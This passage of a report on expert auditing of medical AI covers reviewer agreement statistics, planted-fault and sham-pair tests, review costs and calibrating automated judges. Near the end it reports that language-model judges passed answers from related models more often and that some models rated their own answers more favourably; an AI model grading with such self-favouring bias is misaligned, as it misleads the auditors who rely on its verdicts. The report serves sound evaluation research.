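Over the whole sample, the judge found collapse 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers did. When the two puppy problems were excluded in every language, the ratio fell to 1.17, but kappa rose only to 0.180. These problems therefore explain much of the difference in how often the judge and the reviewers found collapse, but little of their low agreement.

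Beesetty also compared the numbers in each problem across its translations and found defects, including a Chinese problem in which every apartment was vacant instead of eight in each complex. This error changed the answer from 40 to 500. The check could not have caught the missing spots, because every number in those problems was correct.

### How the order of tests changed the result

The judge could report several faults in one answer. It did so for 50.1% of the failures, and the faults were nearly always collapse and drift together. To give each failure a single label, Beesetty's program tested for the faults in a fixed order, starting with collapse, and stopped at the first match. When Beesetty tested for drift first and changed nothing else, drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models.

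Across all six possible orders, collapse accounted for between 26.4% and 76.4% of failures. Anyone who saw only one of these figures would have mistaken it for a fact about the models. Beesetty withdrew the claim that collapse was the leading failure and instead reported the share of failures with any evidence of collapse, which does not depend on the order. That share still depends on the judge's original instructions, so it is not a sound estimate of how often models fail in this way.

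The same problem can arise with human reviewers. If a physician may choose only one fault for each faulty step, the instructions need a rule for which fault takes priority, and the totals will partly reflect that rule. It is safer to let her mark every fault that applies and count each one separately.

### High agreement with a kappa near zero

Kappa can also be close to zero when reviewers almost always agree, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, used a language model to tag thousands of health questions by features such as topic and level of risk. Two physicians then rated the tags on 80 of the questions. They both considered the tag reasonable on 92–95% of questions, yet kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18.

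For the risk tags, the published percentages imply that one physician approved all 64 in this comparison and the other approved 60, so they agreed on 60 of 64, or 93.8%. But a physician who approves every tag will match all of the other's approvals, regardless of whether the tags are correct. The agreement expected by chance is therefore also 93.8%, and kappa is exactly 0.

Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no question, it uses pₑ = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two reviewers' rates of "yes". Here q is 0.969, so pₑ is only 0.06 and AC1 is 0.93.

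Rajkomar and colleagues treat the low kappa as an artefact and the agreement as genuine. This is reasonable for their purpose of checking that most tags were acceptable. But the kappa of zero is also somewhat informative, because one physician objected to four risk tags and the other to none. An auditor searching for rare faults would care most about those four. She should therefore publish the full table of verdicts and state how many cases both reviewers flagged, out of those that at least one flagged. That count is more informative than a coefficient alone, as it was for the physicians in Google's study of biased medical answers.

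The paradox does not explain the result of the arithmetic study. Raw agreement there was only 50.7%, and AC1 was 0.015.

Agreement also depends on how clearly the cases show what the reviewers are looking for. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues, 2026), two medical residents read computer-written descriptions of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder and judged, among other things, whether the text showed the patient coping in harmful ways. Their agreement on this question had an AC1 of 0.95 when the program writing the text had a detailed map of the patient's psychology, but only 0.36 when it had just basic facts. An agreement figure from clear-cut practice cases may therefore be much too optimistic for the real audit.

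### Agreement among physicians

Physicians agree fairly well on whether a medical answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians judged five language models' answers to the same 200 German questions. Any two physicians gave the same verdict 84.1% of the time on average, and the mean kappa was 0.612. They agreed much less on whether a question was easy, medium or hard, with an alpha of 0.208. The physicians could see a reference answer when judging correctness, but they had no common standard for difficulty, and a neurologist and a paediatrician may well find different questions hard.

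Philipp and colleagues also compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, which gave a mean kappa of 0.709. This is higher than the 0.612 for pairs of physicians because a majority is less affected by individual quirks. It is also the fairer standard for an automated judge whose verdicts are compared with a panel's majority. The best judge in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.694, which is about the same as the physicians' agreement with the majority but would look better than human agreement if compared with the figure for pairs.

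Ratings of safety can be far less consistent. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists worked alone, rating eight qualities from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each reply. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about those on attention deficit disorder.

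Agreement was lowest on how well a reply made clear the limits of an AI system, with an ICC of 0.087 and an alpha of −0.203. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. Both had applied their standards consistently, but the standards differed. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist wanted the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional, while the other was satisfied if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

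The poor ICCs exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since a rating was on average only about half a point from the mean of the three ratings. The ICC compares differences between raters with differences between cases, so it falls when the cases are similar in quality. If most replies were fairly good, even small differences between psychiatrists would lower it a great deal. But similar quality can't explain the dispute about the limits of AI, where the average scores of the strictest and most lenient psychiatrists were 1.7 points apart.

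A similar task produced much better agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their alpha was 0.77. The clinicians used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when needed. They also trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. All of them worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test, so they may already have had similar habits.

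The form also settled the question that had divided the psychiatrists, by requiring clinicians to mark a chatbot down for failing to tell users that it is an AI, even if they considered the disclosure unnecessary. Much of the higher agreement may therefore come from decisions made by the form's designers. The form is useful if the auditor wants to apply those decisions consistently, but the agreement does not show that clinicians in general would make them.

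### What extra reviewers add

Averaging several experts' ratings gives a more reliable result than using one expert's. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much more:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In this formula, r is the reliability of a single expert's ratings, such as the single-rater ICC, and k is the number of experts. The psychiatrists' single-rater ICC over all eight qualities was 0.269. For three psychiatrists, the formula gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525, which is what Jafari and colleagues report for the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings.

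| Reliability of one expert | Two experts | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 (limits of AI) | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 0.269 (all eight qualities) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

An auditor would need nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75 for the ratings as a whole, and 32 to reach it for the ratings of the limits of AI. If one expert's ratings already reach 0.60, adding a second expert is enough to reach 0.75. Each additional expert adds less than the one before, so at some point the money is better spent on more cases.

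The formula assumes that experts make their mistakes independently. Suppose each expert's error has a variance of σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of c. The variance of the error in their average is then

σ² × [c + (1 − c)/k]

With more experts, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not change. If one expert's typical error is 1 point and c is 0.3, the average of ten experts has a typical error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.32 if their errors were independent. Adding more experts while c stays at 0.3 cannot bring the typical error below about 0.55 points.

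When reviewers share a blind spot, their errors also raise agreement, so the panel looks more reliable than it is. If an image generator adds a faint blotch to every malignant version of a mole, each new dermatologist will probably record it too. Most reviewers likewise missed Med-PaLM 2's misconception about skin thickness. Only outside evidence, such as a test on the model or a check of the medical literature, can expose such errors.

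Averaging ratings does not resolve differences in standards. The average of the strict psychiatrist's 2 and the lenient one's 4 is 3, a rating neither of them would accept. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it would still depend on how many of them applied each standard.

### Settling disagreements or reporting them

One approach is to treat disagreement as noise and remove it. The auditor takes a majority vote, asks another expert to break ties, or has the reviewers discuss the case until they agree (adjudication). Bentley and colleagues used majority votes. In the German study, most questions had only two reviewers, and a tenth physician voted whenever the reviewers left at least one of the five answers unsettled. The extra vote resolved 2,537 of 2,770 open verdicts.

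That success rate is weak evidence that the verdicts were right, because when two physicians are split between "correct" and "incorrect", a third vote for either label produces a majority. An auditor who needs a single label for each case has to settle ties somehow, but a two-to-one verdict is less certain than a unanimous one, and the published data should show which verdicts were split.

The other approach treats disagreement as a finding. Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped their psychiatrists. One of them would have had to give up a defensible standard, and a long discussion might have measured willingness to conform instead of professional judgement. They recommend that experts state their clinical approach before they start, that researchers report the ratings for each approach, and that cases with strong disagreement go to a person for closer review. James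 also suggests that preserving disagreement may be better than forcing a single answer when the task is subjective.

Sometimes the case itself causes the disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed physicians' 60,896 yes-or-no judgements of chatbot answers for HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Differences in how lenient physicians were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so replacing the harshest graders would have done little to reduce disagreement.

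These results favour rewriting unclear cases before recruiting more reviewers, but the gain is likely to be modest because missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The result for medical uncertainty also does not rule out real differences of opinion, since two physicians can agree on the medical facts and still disagree about how cautious a chatbot should be.

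In an expert audit, adjudication makes sense when someone can check the answer, such as whether one photograph is pinker than another or whether a case includes a kidney test. But whether a chatbot must remind a distressed user that it is an AI is partly a matter of values, so the auditor should report how many experts took each side and why. In either case, the auditor should keep the original verdicts. If Beesetty had kept only a majority label for each answer, most of the puppy answers would have had a reasonable label, but nobody would have had a reason to look at the translations.

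## Whether experts notice faulty reasoning when it is there

Agreement among reviewers doesn't show that they notice faults, because they may all miss the same one. To test whether they notice faults, an auditor has to know where the faults are, and the surest way is to insert them. In a planted-fault test, the auditor mixes cases that have a known fault with sound ones and counts how many of the faults the reviewers find. For written reasoning, she could add to a sound text a mention of a blood test that the patient never had. For an image classifier, she could train a copy to rely on a shortcut, such as a ruler beside the mole, and check whether dermatologists who review its pairs name the ruler.

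The auditor also has to count how often reviewers report a fault where none exists, because someone who marks every text as faulty will find every planted fault. Suppose a physician reads 20 faulty texts and 80 sound ones, and flags 15 of the faulty texts and 12 of the sound ones. She has found 75% of the faults and wrongly flagged 15% of the sound texts, so 12 of her 27 reports are wrong. In a real audit, perhaps only 2 texts in 100 are faulty. At the same rates, she would make about 1.5 correct reports and 14.7 false ones per 100 texts, so about nine in ten of her reports would be wrong.

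Researchers have seldom tested whether people auditing a model notice faulty reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from studies of clinicians who received faulty advice while diagnosing patients.

### Clinicians with faulty advice

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They worked on two cases alone, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's account of the study for the University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describes one biased model that predicted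 a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.

About half of the clinicians also saw a saliency map, a heatmap over the X-ray. For the biased models, it highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The table shows how the clinicians' accuracy changed from their unaided 73.0%.

| Predictions from | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
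| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the loss, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have recovered more than half of it or none. They did not make the bias obvious. To recognise it, a clinician who sees colour over the ribs has to work out that the model is responding to thin bones, that thin bones suggest old age, and that the model is treating age as strong evidence of pneumonia. Heatmaps add little even when nobody has biased the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding saliency maps raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain.

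Planted errors in written advice also worsened diagnoses in the trial of 44 AI-trained physicians that Bihorac describes. Qazi and colleagues ran the trial in Pakistan in 2025 and report it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians' training had covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six cases, and for half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of ChatGPT's six recommendations. This group scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3–19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others.

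These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors didn't affect those cases, the raw gap of 11.6 points means the physicians lost about 23 points on the three cases with bad advice. The loss was probably larger among those who read the bad advice, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much training helps.

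Experience reduces this over-reliance, known as automation bias, but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In an audit, a reviewer who has read ten sound texts in a row may skim the eleventh, so auditors should spread planted faults through the whole session.

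### How using advice differs from auditing

These clinicians' scores measure how far bad advice misled them, not whether they noticed anything wrong with the model. None of them was auditing a model. A clinician might find a heatmap odd and still follow the prediction, or ignore the prediction without noticing a fault.

The results probably understate how well experts would do in an audit, because auditors look for faults and have little reason to defer to the model. They also see many more cases. Each clinician in the study by Jabbour and colleagues saw three biased predictions, but someone who reviewed fifty might well notice that the model kept diagnosing pneumonia in patients over 80.

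A later trial also suggests that people catch more errors when something draws their attention to the errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4–13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. Only the benchmark accuracy would be suitable for an audit, since a rating of each case could sway the expert's own verdict.

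The planted errors in these trials pointed towards wrong diagnoses, which a physician can catch by working out the diagnosis herself. Auditing is harder in one respect, because an auditor also wants to find faulty reasoning behind right answers, and knowing the right answer doesn't help much with that.

### Wrong explanations for right diagnoses

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 patients, either unaided or with advice from GPT-4. The advice took one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice, recorded where they occurred, and added none.

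The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 points above the unaided group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's. For the second format, the model's diagnosis is the first one on its list.

| Form of advice | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation |
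|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 30.6% | 90.1% | 81.2% |
| List of five | 80.0% | 87.7% | 75.0% |
| Step by step | 30.4% | 90.8% | 94.0% |

The first column only partly supports their conclusion. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were far less likely to adopt a wrong diagnosis than those who saw a list, but no less likely than those who saw little or no explanation. Some of the advantage came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

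The last column matters most for an audit. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning agreed with it about as often whether the explanation was right or wrong. They may still have noticed the faulty explanations, since a radiologist who spotted a wrong step but already knew the diagnosis would count as agreeing. With only 20 cases, one or two could also account for the whole column. An auditor therefore cannot infer from a physician's decision whether she noticed a bad step, and has to ask her to mark the steps.

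Less experienced readers may be especially vulnerable to bad explanations. In a trial of 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading AI explanations lowered the students' accuracy, while correct ones gave no significant improvement (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). Among students who saw misleading explanations, confidence did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, so an auditor could not have filtered out the mistakes by asking the students how sure they were.

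Junior clinicians also do badly when researchers measure detection directly. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. About 13% of the clinicians found none, and detection did not improve when the clinical stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, and specialists reading for an audit might do much better.

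### Tests closer to an audit

An auditor often has no idea which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation by planting shortcuts in training data and training models that verifiably relied on them. They tested three kinds of explanation:

- feature attribution, which includes saliency maps
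- concept activation, which measures how far a model responds to a concept that the user has chosen
- training-point ranking, which lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction

All three methods were ineffective when the user did not know about the shortcut in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also falsely indicated that models relied on a shortcut. An expert who accurately described such an attribution map would report a fault the model did not have.

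*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective after all. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut. This is a sensible way to test an explanation method, but an auditor normally has one model and no clean copy to compare it with. An expert who sees only one model may miss a difference that a metric can detect between two, and cannot find the shortcut in an explanation that contains no sign of it.

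*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) includes more evidence about people, though its subject is the design of machine learning experiments. The researchers used a language model to plant one flaw, such as tuning a system on its own test data, in each experiment they took from published papers. The flaw typically changed about 2% of a text of roughly 1,050 words. People with graduate-level training in machine learning then compared the original and flawed versions of 210 experiments, using software that highlighted every difference. One person reviewed each pair, knowing that one version contained a planted flaw but not which one.

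The reviewers chose the original in 123 pairs (59%) and the flawed version in 73, and marked 14 as unclear. After learning what each flaw was, they judged whether it was real and serious enough to make the design worse, and accepted 166 of the 210 as valid. In those 166 pairs, they had chosen the original in 114, the flawed version in 46, and neither in 6. So in 52 pairs, a reviewer failed to identify a flaw that she later agreed was real, even though the changed words were highlighted.

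Some of the 114 correct choices were probably lucky. If reviewers who did not see the flaw guessed evenly, about 46 of them guessed right, matching the 46 who guessed wrong. That leaves roughly 68 real detections, or 41% of the valid flaws. The sample was harder than average because it deliberately included many pairs that leading AI models had got wrong. But a reviewer who had picked the flawed version had some incentive to dismiss the flaw, which would remove a miss from the count. Ebadian and colleagues say that the choices should not count as a measure of human performance, because the study's purpose was to check the flaws.

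The reviewers judged 44 of the planted flaws ambiguous or invalid, most often because they saw the change as a reasonable alternative or a trade-off. An expert who doesn't report such a change hasn't missed an error, so auditors who plant faults in medical reasoning should likewise have other experts confirm, before the test begins, that each one is really a fault.

The study also suggests that comparing two versions is easier than judging one. When the language models in the study had to rate each design separately, their accuracy fell by 4 to 19 points. If the same is true of people, an expert who reads a single reasoning text will miss more flaws than the reviewers of these pairs did.

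### How many cases it takes to find a fault

The detection rate matters most for faults that appear in only a few cases. Let p be the share of cases in which a fault appears, q the chance that an expert notices it when it does, and n the number of cases she reviews. The chance that any one case reveals the fault is pq, so the chance that it does not is 1 − pq. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of them reveals the fault is (1 − pq)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one does is

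P = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 2% of cases and an expert notices it half the time, the chance that the expert notices it at least once in 100 cases is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The table shows how this chance changes with the detection rate. The first row uses the junior clinicians' detection rate for hallucinations.

| Chance of noticing the fault (q) | Chance of finding it in 100 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
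|---|---|---|
| 0.158 | 27% | about 950 |
| 0.5 | 63% | about 300 |
| 0.9 | 84% | about 165 |

An expert noticing a fault once is also weak evidence. In the middle row, she would notice a fault once on average in 100 cases, and the chance that she notices one three or more times is about 8%. If she also reports a fault in 3% of the sound cases, she will make about three false reports alongside her one true report.

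The formula assumes that the expert has an independent chance of noticing the fault in each case, but often she either knows what to look for or doesn't. Suppose half of all experts always notice a certain fault and the other half never do. The average detection rate is still 0.5, but the chance that one expert finds the fault in 100 cases is only 43%, because half the time the auditor picks someone who never notices it. Doubling the number of cases raises the chance to 49%, while having a second expert read the same 100 cases raises it to 65%.

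A planted-fault test can show whether an audit needs more cases or more experts. More cases will help if every expert finds about half of the faults, but it is better to add experts if some find nearly all of them and others almost none. The test has to be fairly large, because an expert who finds 10 of 20 planted faults could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Experts may also find a smaller share of real faults, since auditors can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of.

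### Sham pairs

Auditors who work with counterfactual pairs can measure false reports with sham pairs, in which the two versions of a case differ only in ways the model ignores. The term comes from the sham treatments in medical trials, which look like the real treatment but leave out the active part. Experts review the sham pairs mixed in with real ones, without knowing which are which. Anything the audit concludes about the model from a sham pair is a false report.

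To make a sham pair, the auditor needs to know that the model ignores the difference between the two images. If adding a freckle beside the mole leaves a classifier's score unchanged in several hundred photographs, a pair that differs only in that freckle is a reasonable sham. An unchanged score in a single pair is not enough, because two changes can cancel out. For example, darker pigment might raise the score while reduced redness lowers it.

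A dermatologist who writes "more freckles" about this pair is correct, because the freckle is there, but the auditor would be wrong to conclude that the classifier uses freckles. Sham pairs therefore measure false reports from the whole method, including those the image generator contributes to. To test the dermatologist alone, the auditor can include pairs of identical images, where any difference the dermatologist reports is imaginary.

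For an audit like the one of skin-cancer classifiers, useful shams would contain the incidental changes that a generator tends to make. If the dermatologists record a difference in background colour in 40% of the real pairs and 35% of the shams, most of those notes probably have nothing to do with the classifier. If they record one in only 5% of the shams, the notes are much better evidence.

Sham pairs do not appear in the published accounts of the skin-cancer audit, Google's audit of eight imaging tasks or its study of biased medical answers. No other published expert audit seems to have used them either, though a less prominent one may have. DeGrave and colleagues' red-dot test checked the generator for irrelevant changes but did not measure the dermatologists' false reports. *Tampered ML* used something similar in its practice example, a harmless rewording meant to distract reviewers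 from the real flaw, but nobody counted how many reviewers mistook the rewording for the flaw.

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, systematically tested the effect of irrelevant evidence, but the auditor was a language model. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, wrote reports on 60 passages from AI policy documents, citing evidence that included data on the internal workings of another model. In one condition, Yoo replaced that data with data from a different passage. The auditor model cited almost as many pieces of evidence as it did with the original data, 9.65 per report compared with 10.13.

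The five reviewers in this study, whose work Yoo calls human review, wrote reference answers and scored the reports. Of the 60 reports with mismatched evidence, they rated 39 as both largely correct about the policy and seriously misusing evidence. Only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The study does not show how often a human auditor would accept mismatched evidence, but the same design would work with people. Researchers could give radiologists a saliency map made for a different patient's X-ray and count how many object.

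## What expert review costs and how to use fewer hours

Planted faults, sham pairs and extra reviewers make an audit more reliable, but they also take more of the experts' time. Even with the skin-cancer audit's basic design, the main review would have taken the two dermatologists about 48 hours in total. DeGrave and colleagues report a pace of 20 pairs in about half an hour, which comes to about 24 hours for each dermatologist's 960 pairs.

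### The price of the skin-cancer audit

The dermatologists co-wrote the study, so any price for their time is an estimate. Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train and evaluate AI systems, offered physicians $130 to $180 an hour in an undated listing, *Medical Expert*. At those rates, 48 hours would cost $6,240 to $8,640. The average American dermatologist earned $164.84 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. At that wage, the 48 hours would cost $7,912. A reasonable round figure is $8,000, or about $4 each time a dermatologist looks at a pair. At Mercor's average for experts in all fields, $86 an hour according to Fortune (2026), the same hours would cost about half as much.

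This total leaves out the screening for artifacts. Each of the 889 clinical photographs had ten generated versions, two for each classifier. At an assumed five seconds per image, checking all 8,890 would take each dermatologist more than 12 hours, though the automatic screen would have removed some first. The dermatoscope images would take more time.

Each of the ten image generators also took a week to a month to train on a graphics card, for a total of 1,680 to 7,200 hours. If renting an older card costs 20 cents an hour, training all ten would cost only about $340 to $1,440. The delay is a bigger problem, because an auditor with a single card would wait between ten weeks and ten months.

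$8,000 is a modest cost for five classifiers, but an auditor has to repeat much of the work whenever a developer releases a new version, and reviews of language models can be far larger. Reading 10,000 short answers at a minute each takes 167 hours. At $155 an hour, the middle of Mercor's range, one physician would cost about $26,000 and three about $77,500.

### More cases or more reviewers per case

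Suppose an auditor can pay for 600 judgements and wants to know how often a model's written reasoning contains a fault. She could have one expert read each of 600 texts, or three experts read each of 200. With m texts and k experts per text, the variance of her estimate is

V = σc²/m + σe²/(mk)

Here σc² is the real variation between texts, and σe² is the variation between experts' verdicts on the same text. The square root of V is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate. If experts report a fault in about 30% of their verdicts, the two variances add to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Suppose σc² is 0.10 and σe² is 0.11, which means the experts agree only moderately well.

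| Experts per text | Texts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1.9 percentage points |
| 2 | 300 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 200 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 100 | 3.4 |

One expert per text is best here. Every row has 600 judgements in total, so σe²/(mk) stays the same, while σc²/m grows as the number of texts falls.

The answer changes if the cases themselves are expensive. Let a be the cost of making and screening a case and b the cost of one judgement. The best number of experts per case is then

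k = √[(a/b) × (σe²/σc²)]

If producing a case takes as many resources as four judgements, the best number of reviewers per case, k, is √(4 × 1.1), or about 2. Two reviewers per pair was therefore a sensible choice for the skin-cancer audit, where every pair had to come from a generator that was slow to train and then pass two screens.

The formula for V also assumes that no expert is stricter than another overall. If experts' personal rates of reporting faults vary with a standard deviation of σr, and R experts share the work equally, the variance increases by σr²/R. If σr is 5 percentage points, splitting the 600 texts between two experts would give a standard error of 4.0 points, and splitting them among ten would give 2.4. Adding texts cannot reduce the standard error for two experts below 3.5 points. Dividing the texts among many experts therefore makes the estimate more precise, even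 if each text has only one reader.

An auditor who needs to know which texts are faulty, not just how many, needs several experts per text and some overlap to measure how far the experts agree. Philipp and colleagues combined the two approaches in their study of German medical questions. Nine physicians received 1,000 questions each, including 200 that everyone answered and 800 that each shared with only one colleague. This covered 3,800 questions with 9,000 reviews, plus those of a tenth physician. Having all ten physicians review everything would have taken 38,000 reviews.

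### Calibrating an automated judge on experts

A language model can label 10,000 texts in the time a physician takes to read a few dozen, but its labels are useful only if the auditor knows how they differ from an expert's.

1. Experts label a random sample of cases without seeing the judge's verdicts.
2. The auditor uses part of the sample to improve the judge's instructions and sets the rest aside.
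3. She runs the judge on the part she set aside. For each kind of fault, she calculates its sensitivity, the share of the experts' faults that it found, and its specificity, the share of sound cases that it left unflagged.
4. The judge labels the remaining cases, and the auditor uses the expert labels to correct the totals.

The cases in step 3 have to be new to the judge because instructions tuned on a set of cases will look better on those cases than on others. Tuning can make a large difference, as the judge's new instructions did in the arithmetic study.

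The choice of model matters too. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, Basu (2026) had two models count the reasoning steps needed to answer questions about patients' health records. Three physicians counted the steps for 50 of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the physicians' majority with a kappa of 0.916, compared with 0.311 for GPT-4o, which had the same instructions.

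Basu calculated that an auditor needs about 100 expert-labelled cases to show that a judge's kappa exceeds 0.60, if its true value is 0.80. Labelling 100 cases is affordable, but a random sample of that size contains only about five examples of a fault that appears in 5% of cases, too few to measure the judge's sensitivity to it.

### A judge that missed half the critical errors

Two recent medical studies checked automated judges against specialists and got very different results. *BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can follow a disease through a series of brain scans. It broke each patient's history into six questions, from finding the abnormality to writing a final summary, and a judge based on GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. To check the judge, two neuroradiologists independently graded 60 answers about ten patients with tumours, which took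 each about an hour.

Basu used the smaller GPT-4o mini to judge whether a model's answer to a health-record question agreed with a clinician's reference answer. Three physicians made the same judgment for 79 answers without seeing GPT-4o mini's verdicts.

| | BrainTRACE | Health records |
|---|---|---|
| Task in the check | Flag answers with a critical error | Mark answers correct or incorrect |
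| Answers checked | 60 | 79 |
| Agreement between experts (kappa) | 0.767 | 0.566 |
| Agreement of judge with experts (kappa) | 0.475 and 0.552 | 0.911, with the majority |

In *BrainTRACE*, the judge had perfect specificity because it never flagged an answer that either neuroradiologist considered free of critical errors. But its sensitivity was 0.484 against one neuroradiologist and 0.536 against the other. The published figures imply that the judge flagged 15 answers, while the neuroradiologists flagged 31 and 28. The two neuroradiologists had 26 flagged answers in common, and the judge missed 11 of those.

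The judge's flags can therefore save an expert only a little reading. Even if she accepted all 15 flags without checking, she would still have to read the other 45 answers, because the first neuroradiologist found a critical error in 16 of them. The perfect specificity is also uncertain because it was measured on only 29 sound answers, so the true false-alarm rate could still be about 10%.

When the judge missed a critical error, the answer could still fail in Lan and colleagues' main results, because it also had to include the required facts and avoid unsupported claims. But anyone who used the judge's flags to estimate how often the models made critical errors would have gotten about half the neuroradiologists' figure.

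The health-record judge did much better, matching the physicians' majority on 96.2% of answers, probably in part because it had the easier task of comparing an answer with a reference. When it also had to classify the error, as an audit of reasoning requires, its agreement with the physicians fell to 89% for reasoning errors, 83% for omissions and 73% for hallucinations. Comparing a judge with a majority, as in the German study, also usually gives a higher figure than comparing it with individual physicians.

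An earlier check in the same study shows that the judge's agreement with a physician can depend on which physician the auditor asks. A strict physician accepted 13 of 100 answers as correct and a lenient one accepted 26. The judge accepted 14, and its kappa was 0.957 with the strict physician and 0.572 with the lenient one. Basu had chosen the strict standard in advance, which is a fair way to choose between them. An auditor who calibrated the judge on the lenient physician would have reported nearly twice the accuracy for the same answers.

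Judges may also favour models related to them. Of 52 sampled GPT-5.4 answers, the GPT-4o judge in *BrainTRACE* passed 32.7%, while judges from Google and Anthropic each passed 15.4%. The German study found that four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than unrelated models did. Basu found no such bias when Claude Haiku 4.5 regraded GPT-4o's answers. It is still sensible to choose a judge from a different developer than the audited model, and to have a second judge regrade a sample.

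### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, a way to combine many cheap labels with a few reliable ones. Applied to an audit, it starts with the judge's fault rate over all the cases that only the judge has labelled. It then adds a correction, which is the average difference between the expert's label and the judge's label on cases that both have seen:

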